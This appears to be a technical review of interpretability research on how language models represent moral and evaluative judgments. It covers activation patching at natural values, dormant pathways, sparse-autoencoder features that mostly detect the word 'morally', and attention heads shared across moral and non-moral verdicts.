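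A test of the "known" feature is more conclusive. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole hidden state at the name's last token from the common-name prompt to the rare-alias prompt recovered 10.6 points of this gain. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the feature did not carry the useful information at that token.

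Natural values sometimes have larger effects than these. In the same model, setting a refusal direction to the average value it takes on prompts that instruct the model to refuse raised refusals by 29 points.

### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

An SAE feature might fail because the autoencoder captured the concept badly, so Che and Li also computed difference-in-means directions for known and unknown entities. They also tested a set of features for grammatical agreement.

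| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

Installing the "unknown" values raised Llama's abstentions on 400 questions about known entities from 120 to 280, but removing them lowered its abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities only from 299 to 287. A researcher would conclude that the direction explains nearly all of the behaviour from the installation test alone, but almost none of it from the removal test alone. Other components may carry the same information in Llama, or later ones may compensate for the removal. In Gemma, abstention depends on the direction,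 but the direction isn't enough to produce it.

The agreement features passed all three tests. These 147 features, spread across six places in the network, help the model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li tested them on nouns that had not been used to find them.

Even here, the result depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the model. The figures in the table come from adding the features' output vectors to the hidden state in the required amounts. The researchers also tried changing the hidden state so that the autoencoder's readings matched the requested values almost exactly. This was far more accurate than the first method, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. More accurate readings need not strengthen the effect, because later layers take the hidden state itself as input.

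### Dormant pathways

Even when a component has a natural value, the network as a whole may be in a state that never normally occurs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three neurons. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x. The first neuron has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero.

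The next intervention uses the direction halfway between the first and second neurons, and copies the network's position along it from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works perfectly, but only because it activates the second neuron, which is inactive on every real input. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. The direction's value is natural, and its installation and removal fractions would both be 1, so a direction can pass Che and Li's tests even though the model does not normally use it. Che and Li acknowledge that natural feature values can produce unnatural hidden states. They edit the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues argue that this illusion is less likely than inside an MLP.

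Makelov and colleagues also looked for the problem in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model must name Mary rather than John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the model's position along it changes the output in the intended way. Copying along a direction inside one MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but copying all the activity in that MLP slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%.

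Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these effects as facts about the network's geometry. They note that the 46.7% reduction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually contribute to the answer, so three effects of this size together would change it.

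Wu and colleagues also claim that the check for ignored parts rejects good directions. The third neuron in the three-neuron network carries the input, but they calculate that its direction loses 80% of its effect once the ignored part is removed. This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and when the remaining vector is rescaled to that length, it transfers the full change from 1 to 5. The remaining part of the dormant direction does the same, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. In GPT-2, the comparison with the whole MLP is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

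A learned direction can have more effect than the whole state that contains it, so a larger effect is not stronger evidence that the model uses the direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state changes the log-odds by 2 and copying one direction changes them by 3, the rest of the state must change them by about −1. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to select one whose effect is partly cancelled by the rest of the state. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole final state did. Across the models tested, most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to reproduce the natural change instead.

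### How often interventions take unnatural routes

Interventions often put a model into states it doesn't reach in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such states when intervening with difference-in-means directions, sparse autoencoders and learned directions. Even copying a single neuron's activation from one input to another can produce them. If two neurons' joint activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, copying the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim being tested, since a developer who only wants to control the output may not care how the intervention produces its effect.

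Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily interventions work through hidden pathways. They planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual internal states. They then trained directions on these altered models in a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal ranges, between 81% and 100% of the directions' successes relied mainly on the pathways. Successful interventions that used a planted pathway also typically stayed closer to natural states than those that worked through the model's normal mechanism. An intervention can therefore stay close to natural states and still succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

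The results for unaltered models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen trained directions that had to avoid the most likely genuine ones. About 30% of those directions' successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. However, the check can miss unusual combinations of normal values. It detected 80–94% of cases where planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of cases where every neuron stayed within its range. It is still unknown how often real models contain pathways that keep every neuron within its range.

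### Labels, selectivity and effects

The label of an SAE feature may not predict what happens when researchers change the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about its nature at five steering strengths:

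| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

With positive steering at +500, the model often began writing about thought and introspection instead of giving disclaimers. If the feature only promoted disclaimers, positive steering should have preserved or increased them. However, only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, so part of the change comes from the text breaking down.

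Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, with text as varied as normal. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label, but the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is active rather than what it does. Their evidence supports this for strong steering, such as the strength of 500 used in Qwen, which is about a third of the hidden state's typical length. The label might still be accurate for the feature's effects at natural values. The researchers found no other clear switch of this kind among the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen.

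They also found that steering one feature at a time can miss a role that features play jointly. Suppressing any one of three features at a strength of −500 left recipes and instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. The same thing happened in only 6 of 2,400 answers when the researchers disturbed the hidden state by a similar amount in random directions.

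Labels based on correlation can still be useful for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features in Gemma 2 to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by how well each feature's activity predicted a tag. These features often steered the model's text towards the matching topic. The full method came close to a fine-tuned comparison model on a steering benchmark, but it also screened features for their influence on the output. The researchers forced the features to values between 100 and 575 and chose the best value for each, so their results don't show whether the model normally uses these features.

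The most selective features aren't necessarily the most influential. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in GPT-2 small that respond strongly to particular names. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name, but the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts when fifteen were removed at once. More selective features tended to have less effect, with a correlation of −0.56. A researcher who kept only the most selective value features could therefore discard more influential ones.

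### What Woodward's account permits

Under Woodward's definition, an intervention may set a component to a value it never takes in ordinary use. By this standard, the "unknown" feature in Gemma is a cause of abstention, because forcing it to 118 makes the model abstain more often. But this doesn't explain why the model abstained on a question where the feature's value was 5.

Researchers can solve this problem within Woodward's framework by stating which values the component can take. The feature's unedited values ran from −8 to 31.7, and there is only weak evidence that changes within that range affect abstention. A claim about a value direction should likewise include a range, such as "raising the honesty direction from 1 to 4 raises the score for keeping the wallet by 0.20."

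Prohibiting every intervention that creates an unnatural state would rule out some informative ones. Neurons M and R cancel each other, so an experimenter can detect M's contribution only by holding R off while M is on, which never happens naturally. This intervention is informative because M is active on ordinary prompts. In the three-neuron network, however, the effect passes through a neuron that is never active on real inputs. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether the components that carry an intervention's effect also vary on ordinary prompts, although this wouldn't detect unusual combinations of normal values.

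### How natural the interventions on values are

None of the main value-steering results described earlier comes from an intervention known to stay within the natural range. The researchers set the size of their edits in other ways:

| Study | Edit | Basis for its size | Are the edited values natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Add a value vector with α = 4 | Loss of less than five points on a knowledge test | Not established |
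| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* | Add or subtract up to 6% of the hidden state's average length | Coherence of the text | Not established |
| Tam | Push by 15–30% of the hidden state's length | Fixed percentages | Not established |
| Su and colleagues | Multiply some neurons' activations and set others to zero or below | A formula based on how often each neuron is active | Plausible for single neurons, unknown for the combination |
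| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Copy activations from a right-leaning copy of the model | Values observed in that copy | Natural for the copy, not established for the original |

A model can keep its general knowledge and write fluently even when its internal state has a value along one direction that never occurs naturally. Adding a difference-in-means vector with a coefficient of 1 moves the average state of one group to the average of the other. If Han and colleagues did not rescale their vectors, α = 4 moves the state four times as far.

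Push sizes given as percentages of the hidden state's length are also hard to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state typically extends along a random direction by about 1.6% of its length, so Tam's pushes are roughly 10 to 20 times as large. Hidden states probably vary more along the partisan direction than along a random one, so the pushes could still be within the normal range, but checking this requires measuring that range.

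Copying activations from a fine-tuned model avoids having to choose an arbitrary intervention strength. But the fine-tuned model has different weights, and the original model may never produce that combination of activations.

The value vectors would be easy to test at natural values. A researcher could pair similar requests for advice, one where the model favours benevolence and one where it doesn't, and copy the model's position along the benevolence vector from each request to the other. Dividing each resulting change by the natural contrast would give the installation and removal fractions. A large installation fraction would support the claim that the vector's ordinary values are enough to produce benevolent advice, and a large removal fraction would support the claim that the model uses them.

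## Checking whether the component responds to values or to wording

A head can pass the installation and removal tests at natural values without being specific to morality. Suppose the model's verdicts on keeping and returning a lost wallet both depend on one head. The same head might matter just as much when the model judges whether a soup is well made. The experiments would have shown that the head affects moral verdicts, but it would be wrong to call it a "moral head".

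Liga and colleagues tested this possibility in 14 models whose weights are public. A component that changes the answer to their theft prompt could be responding to any of three things, each of which predicts a different pattern:

| What the component responds to | Predicted effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger on moral prompts than on others, with or without the word "morally" |
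| Judgment by any norm | Equal on moral prompts and on prompts about manners or prudence, with or without the word |
| The word "morally" | Large on any prompt with the word, small without it |

### Pairs that differ in one respect

The test uses 227 minimal pairs of short phrases. The two phrases in each pair have the same number of tokens and differ in one to three of them.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse version) |
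|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
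| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / after severe drought |

Liga and colleagues call the 107 prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs "normative" because in them someone's conduct or work meets or breaks a nonmoral standard. The descriptive pairs are not about whether anyone's conduct meets a standard.

Five annotators reviewed 242 candidate pairs without knowing the intended class of each. They chose the better version, said whether the pair involved judging anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how relevant each of the five standards was. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with the intended better version and the intended class. The average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative pairs.

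Each phrase appears in two main formats, which Liga and colleagues call frames. Both begin by calling a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tyre bad, which makes the model more likely to continue with an evaluative word. The phrase comes next, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The score is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones. The difference in score between the two versions of the phrase measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

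Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, their planned analyses and how they would interpret each possible result. This guards against picking out a chance finding from so many comparisons.

### Why almost every head looks moral at first

The tested heads came from an earlier activation-patching search that used 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive control pairs. For each model, the researchers chose the ten heads whose effects were most clearly larger on the moral pairs than on the controls. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs, so most of its heads count as moral by this measure.

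Comparing raw effects is misleading because all the effects were larger on the moral pairs. The sum of their absolute values across all heads averaged 3.5 on a moral pair and 1.6 on a control pair. A head with an effect of 0.070 on moral pairs and 0.032 on controls would seem more than twice as responsive to morality, although it accounts for 2% of the total in both cases. Comparing each head's share of the total removes this distortion. The top head in Llama 3.2 1B had a raw effect 4.6 times as large on moral pairs as on controls, but its share was only 2.4 times as large.

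Even the difference in shares may not come from morality. The control prompts ended in phrases such as "is typically", used different answer words and described things like the weather in Paris. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 normative pairs that also ended in "is morally", the average raw effect was almost identical (a ratio of 1.03, compared with 2.25 for the original controls). So the larger effects came from the prompts' format, the answer words or the contrast between conduct and things, but this comparison can't separate those explanations.

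Testing the heads on new pairs removes the luck involved in selecting them, but a bias remains. Any two sets of prompts divide the effect among the heads somewhat differently, so heads chosen on moral pairs will tend to favour other moral pairs. Liga and colleagues measured this bias by also running the selection in reverse. They chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and ten on half of the normative pairs, then tested each set on the other halves:

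| Format | Chosen on moral pairs: moral share / normative share | Chosen on normative pairs: normative share / moral share |
|---|---|---|
| With "morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Without "morally" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "Is morally" without the opening sentences | 1.18 | 0.93 |

A researcher who used only the last format and the moral selection would have reported heads with an 18% preference for moral content. The other rows show that this preference depends on the format and that heads chosen on normative pairs can have a similar preference.

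### The same heads for theft and bad manners

The table shows the main result, which is the share of the effect that the ten heads from the original search carry on each kind of new pair, averaged over the models. The intervals are 97.5% in the first row and 95% in the others.

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral / normative | 1.00 [0.92, 1.07] | 0.90 [0.84, 0.96] |
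| Normative / descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 [1.13, 1.26] | 1.21 [1.14, 1.28] |
| Normative / descriptive, about a person | 1.11 [1.04, 1.19] | 1.00 [0.92, 1.09] |
| Descriptive, about a person / about a thing | 1.08 [1.01, 1.15] | 1.22 [1.11, 1.32] |

The heads carry the same share of the effect when a model judges mockery as when it judges rudeness or careless reasoning. Without the word "morally", their share is slightly smaller on moral pairs. The intervals are narrow, so the ratios near 1 are unlikely to result from a study too small to detect a difference. Under the analysis plan, any interval inside 0.8 to 1.25 counted as no meaningful preference for moral content, and both intervals in the first row fall within that range. The evidence for any single model is weaker, because only eight of the 14 individual intervals lie inside that range with the cue word, and five without it.

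The heads still carry four to five times as large a share as ten random heads when "morally" is not in the prompt, so they are not word detectors either.

In the second row, the heads carry about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, which seems to support calling them norm heads. But the original descriptive pairs were all about things, while the normative pairs were about people doing something. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and nobody's conduct is at issue. They checked these with three language models instead of the human annotators and kept 58.

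Without the cue word, the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones, so the whole difference came from whether the phrases were about people or things. With the cue word, that distinction accounted for about half of the difference. The heads seem to be involved in evaluation in general, including whether an event is good for someone.

The comparison treats ten heads as a group, so one head that responds more to moral content and another that responds more to etiquette could cancel out. To check for this, the researchers selected the heads whose moral share most exceeded their normative share. On fresh pairs, these heads' share was 1.1 to 1.7 times as large for moral pairs as for normative ones, depending on the model and format. But heads selected to separate two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two reached similar ratios, 0.9 to 1.7. By the researchers' criterion,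 no model had heads specific to moral pairs.

Shares also don't show whether a head strengthens or weakens a verdict, so a head that strengthened moral verdicts and weakened verdicts about manners could have equal shares on both. The removal test makes this unlikely for the group as a whole. When Liga and colleagues replaced the ten heads' outputs with their averages, the typical model lost 23% of its preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs. Without the cue word, the losses were 18% and 21%. In ten of the 14 models, the loss on moral pairs was larger than the loss from any of 20 random sets of ten heads.

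### Other prompts and other text

The opening sentences contain "good" and "bad", and the researchers wrote all the pairs, so the result could be specific to these materials. Liga and colleagues therefore tried prompts that contain only the phrase and "is". Removing the ten heads reduced the preference by 24% on moral pairs and 22% on normative ones, compared with 3% for random sets. When the prompts ended in "is socially", the reductions were 37% and 35%.

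Another test used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark that labels each scenario "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The scenarios include a narrator training an enormous dog to shake hands and a narrator smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the average difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

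This is good evidence that the heads matter for text the researchers did not write, but removing them only slightly reduced the typical model's ability to separate acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. With the prompt ending in "This is morally", the model scored a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one 90% of the time before the removal and 86% of the time afterwards. The heads contribute much of the strength of the verdict, but other components are enough to tell most acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. All the scenarios involve moral questions, so this test also can't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

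The heads matter less consistently when the model chooses between two versions labelled A and B. Removing them reduced the preference on moral pairs by about a quarter in the typical model, but this was a larger effect than removing any of the random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models. In two models, the preference grew. Stated values differ between formats, so this limits the claim.

The choice of models and texts also limits the results. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems most people use, and the texts are short English phrases, apart from the ETHICS sentences. Half of the models are tuned to follow instructions, but the researchers gave them raw text to complete, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. The results therefore describe how models finish a sentence with an evaluative word. It is still unknown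 whether the same heads shape moral advice in a conversation.

### Features that detect the word "morally"

Sparse autoencoder features gave a different result from attention heads. Liga and colleagues searched 14 autoencoders, covering seven of the models, for features that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, and found between 37 and 222 in each. Researchers would normally accept these as moral features.

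But the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most neutral ones in "is typically". In Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers swapped the endings and measured the average activation of 91 such features:

| Content | Original ending | Endings swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The features almost stop activating on a moral prompt when "typically" replaces "morally", and they activate on a neutral prompt when it ends in "morally". The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 autoencoders. With the cue word present, descriptive phrases such as the one about the harvest produced between 70% and 99% as much activation as moral phrases. Removing the cue word reduced activation on moral phrases to between 1% and 33% of its level with the word present.

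Tests with other wordings show that the features respond mainly to a word at the end of the prompt. In the next table, the middle column gives the features' typical activation on moral pairs relative to their activation with the wording "is morally", for the ten autoencoders at the seventh layer or deeper. The last column is from a separate search for features that distinguish moral from normative pairs. It gives the number of autoencoders in which such features outnumber those that distinguish two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two.

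| Wording | Relative activation of the original features | Autoencoders in which moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| … is morally | 1.00 | 12 of 14 |
| … is ethically | 0.79 | 7 of 14 |
| … is socially | 0.50 | 2 of 14 |
| … is logically | 0.31 | 0 of 14 |
| Morally speaking, … is | 0.18 | 9 of 14 |
| … is | 0.16 | 3 of 14 |

Moving the moral word to the start of the sentence nearly stops the original features from activating, but moral pairs are still distinct from the other pairs in nine autoencoders. So a moral word anywhere in the prompt seems to increase the difference between how the network represents moral and non-moral norms. This may be because the word suits moral phrases better, since "mocking a child is morally" has a more natural continuation than "forgetting the tent is morally". The etiquette pairs provide some support for this, since they are distinct in five autoencoders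 when the prompt ends in "socially" and in none when it ends in "morally" or has no cue word.

The autoencoders are also a poor instrument for this question. If d is the difference between the hidden states on the two versions of a pair and d̂ the difference between their reconstructions, one can measure how much of d an autoencoder captures with

`R² = 1 − ||d − d̂||² / ||d||²`

A value of 1 means the autoencoder captures the whole difference, and assuming no difference would give 0. With the cue word, the average was below 0 for 13 of the 14 autoencoders. They reconstruct each prompt fairly well but miss most of what distinguishes comforting a child from mocking one. Failing to find moral features is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

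### What is specific to moral content

The models do represent which standard is at stake. Liga and colleagues gave them five worked examples, followed by a prompt ending in "is a matter of". Depending on the model, the annotators' standard received the highest probability on 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards.

This information hardly seems to affect how the ten heads work. A classifier can identify the standard from the heads' combined output with 83% accuracy, but it is just as accurate with the output of ten random heads.

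To find out whether the information affects verdicts, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens. This method estimates from an intermediate hidden state which words the model is likely to produce, by approximating the remaining layers with a linear function. It also gives a direction for the words that name the moral category. In the eight smallest models, they removed this direction from the last position of prompts without the cue word, or swapped it for the direction of another standard.

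In seven of the eight, this lowered the preference for the better version by 2% to 11% on moral pairs and by less, or not at all, on the other pairs. The direction came from the category words, not the test pairs, so selecting it on the test data can't explain the effect. Information that a matter is moral thus contributes a little to the verdict. Removing features that distinguish moral from normative pairs also lowered the preference on moral pairs, by 5% to 10%, in four of ten autoencoders.

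Some of a component's apparent specificity to a moral standard may come from the topic. Phrases about harm to others mention children, strangers and theft more often than phrases about prudence do. To control for this, the researchers wrote 23 "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The scene is the same, but the first is mainly a moral matter and the second mainly a prudential one.

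In four Llama models, small groups of neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs affected both members of a twin about equally. These neurons apparently respond to the kind of harm and not to who suffers it. A classifier trained on the main pairs still picked out the moral member in 90% of the twins, so the hidden state does contain the distinction.

A "moral direction" could represent whether an act is morally good or whether it is a moral matter at all, and steering experiments separate the two. Steering with a direction computed from the better and worse versions of normative pairs made verdicts more favourable on every kind of pair, including the moral ones. Steering with a direction computed from moral phrases minus normative phrases made the models more likely to call something a matter of morality, but lowered their evaluation of everything. A researcher who reports a moral direction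 should therefore say which of the two it tracks.

### Moral foundations against social norms

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also compares moral content with another kind of norm, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about moral components. It covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, the researchers computed a direction by taking the average hidden state on about 200 scenarios about that foundation and subtracting the average on about 200 breaches of social norms. All the scenarios are single sentences of similar length, and the moral ones are not uniformly more negative in tone, so neither length nor negative tone can account for the directions.

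The researchers then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven base models (the versions without later training to act as assistants), every direction separated relevant posts from comparison posts slightly better than chance. The median probability of ranking a relevant post above a comparison post was 0.61 for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, where 0.5 is chance. These figures come from the layer with the largest separation in each case. The directions carry over from invented scenarios to natural writing, but they only weakly predict whether any single post is relevant to a foundation.

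Steering gave stronger results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score for the matching foundation on a moral questionnaire rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength. In 17 of 20 combinations, steering with the ten SAE features closest to each direction had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself.

The count of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction would probably pass fairly often too, though with a smaller effect. The response to a small push is often close to linear for any direction, and the researchers picked the layer with the steepest reliable increase in each case. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the largest push raised the matching score by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

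A further test helps rule out a general tendency to agree. The researchers steered models along the difference between care and authority and measured Schwartz's values, corrected for each model's average rating. In theory, benevolence and universalism should rise while tradition and conformity fall. The change had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 cases, although some of the six scores overlap. All four Llama models matched every prediction about values, but one Mistral model matched none. The same steering shifted political self-descriptions in the predicted direction in only four of 14 models.

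Both studies find that hidden states distinguish moral matters from other norms, and that changing the relevant directions changes what a model says. They differ on how much of moral judgment these directions explain. *Tracing Moral Foundations* describes distinct moral structures that control behaviour, whereas Liga and colleagues attribute most of the verdict to components used in any kind of evaluation.

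The results are compatible because the two methods measure different parts of the process. Subtracting breaches of social norms removes much of the judgment that someone did wrong, and the ten heads in the other study contribute to that judgment. A foundation direction can therefore show that something specific to care exists, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary verdict depends on it.

The outcomes also differ, because the questionnaire measures how strongly a model endorses general concerns and the minimal pairs measure how it judges particular acts.

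In both studies, the components may still be responding to wording or topic rather than values. The foundation scenarios do not end in "morally", so we would not expect features for that word. But in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the features closest to the authority direction is for mentions of assistants and their job titles, as in "assistant professor". One of those closest to fairness is for grading the quality of studies. People checked these labels and accepted the link to the foundation.

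The instructions for writing scenarios about emotional harm also ruled out authority figures. A direction from authority to care could therefore partly reflect whether a scenario lacks bosses and teachers. Matched pairs like the seatbelt one would help too, such as an insult from a manager and the same insult from a stranger.

Probe results can be ambiguous in a similar way. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, using moral sentences and neutral sentences on the same topics. The six probe directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts treated the same way.

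The common part might represent morality in general, or it might represent emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson does not test. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that it could also represent evaluation of any kind, since a neutral sentence contains little to approve or condemn. Adding sentences about bad manners and poor workmanship to the comparison would help distinguish these possibilities.

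### What to call the component

Showing that a component affects an output does not show what the component responds to, which is what a name such as "moral feature" usually describes. The cue-word features are the clearest example. They are mostly detectors of a word, yet they appear to affect moral verdicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, with "morally" in the prompt, removing them lowered the model's preference on moral pairs by 0.27 more than removing random features did. The exact figure is uncertain because the random features made up a smaller part of the hidden state.

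The same removal lowered the preference by 0.19 on normative pairs and 0.10 on descriptive ones. A researcher who had tested only the normative pairs would have found a significant causal effect and features active on moral prompts, and so would have had no reason to doubt the label.

One solution is to name a component after the comparison that supports the name. The ten heads were "moral" when the controls were about the weather in Paris, and "normative" when they were about ripe strawberries and harvests. When the controls included people who win or lose a raffle, Liga and colleagues' other description, a general evaluation circuit, fitted better. Each label was reasonable given the controls used, and a new control could change it again.

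Describing the effect narrowly avoids much of this problem. The label "moral circuit" is more memorable than "heads that strengthen evaluative completions of short phrases", but it could lead readers to expect that removing the heads would leave judgments of etiquette intact.

Dasdan and colleagues propose a "vocabulary-trap" hypothesis: incidental details of a dilemma's setting, such as the lever in a trolley problem, can change a model's verdict by activating features associated with that setting, even when the morally relevant facts stay the same. They did not test this in their audit. A test would present the same dilemma with a lever and with a button, check whether the verdict changes, and then copy the setting-related activity from one version to the other.

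The research on Schwartz's values lacks such controls. To justify calling a direction "benevolence", a researcher could use pairs that differ in benevolence, pairs that differ in another value such as achievement, and pairs that differ only in whether something pleasant happens. Each pair would appear with and without words like "kind" and "caring". If copying the model's position along the direction changed its answers equally on all three types of pair, the direction would represent something closer to approval. If the effect disappeared when those words were removed, the direction would mostly track vocabulary.

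## Choosing the right level and size of component

A single verdict can depend on a neuron, the direction that neuron writes along, a circuit of attention heads, and whatever people mean when they say the model favours benevolence. Changing any of these may change the verdict, so causal tests alone don't determine which of them an explanation should mention.

### A cause of the verdict or a part of reaching it

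Suppose an attention head is active just before a model describes keeping a lost wallet as "wrong". The head's activity comes before the word, so it can be a cause of the word. But if "judging" means the whole process from the prompt to the word, the head's activity can't cause the judging, because it is part of that process. David Lewis held that causes and effects must not overlap. For example, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause speaking its first half. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism's activity and the parts that contribute to it constitutive relevance.

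In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for this relation, called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to the whole's behavior if changing the part's activity can change that behavior, and changing the behavior can change the part's activity. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. To find out whether a neuron belongs to the mechanism, researchers can silence the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, stimulate it directly, or touch the worm and record the neuron's activity.

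For the attention head, the bottom-up half of the test is to change the head's output and check whether the verdict changes. The top-down half is to have the model judge a different act and check whether the head's output changes. The hypothetical neuron N responds to a cue word but has no effect on the verdict, so it passes the top-down half and fails the bottom-up half. Craver excluded blood flow in the brain as a component for the same reason: it increases during mental tasks, but people can still do the tasks when something prevents the increase.

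Michael Baumgartner, with Alexander Gebharter in 2016 and Lorenzo Casini in 2017, objected that the top-down half is impossible. An intervention on the judging, in Woodward's sense, would have to affect the head only through the judging. But the judging consists of activations, so nobody can change it without changing some of them. When a researcher replaces "keeping" with "returning", the new word changes the head's input directly, not by first changing the judging.

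Craver and colleagues reply that each of these experiments intervenes at some stage of a process that runs from an input to an output, and never on a whole. A part is relevant if it lies causally between the two, meaning that the input affects the part and the part affects the output. They call the revised test "matched interlevel experiments". The table applies it to the head, using the invented scores from the patching example, which are the log-odds of "acceptable" over "wrong".

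| Step | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | Run the prompt about returning the wallet with the head's output from the prompt about keeping it | Score falls from 0.60 to 0.40 |
| Stimulate the part | Run the prompt about keeping the wallet with the head's output from the other prompt | Score rises from −0.20 to −0.08 |
| Supply the input and record the part | Run the prompt about returning the wallet | The head's output differs from its output on the other prompt |
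| Check that the values match | Compare the outputs used in the interventions with the recorded ones | They are the same, because the researcher copied them |

The head passes if the outcome is the log-odds but fails if the outcome is the more probable verdict, because "acceptable" is still more probable at log-odds of 0.40 and "wrong" is still more probable at −0.08. So whether the head counts as part of the mechanism depends on how one describes what the mechanism does.

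The last step rules out interventions at irrelevant strengths. Overstimulating a worm's touch neuron can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair never does, so the neuron's death doesn't help explain the response to touch. Similarly, steering a direction to 40 would fail this step if the direction never exceeds 6 on ordinary prompts.

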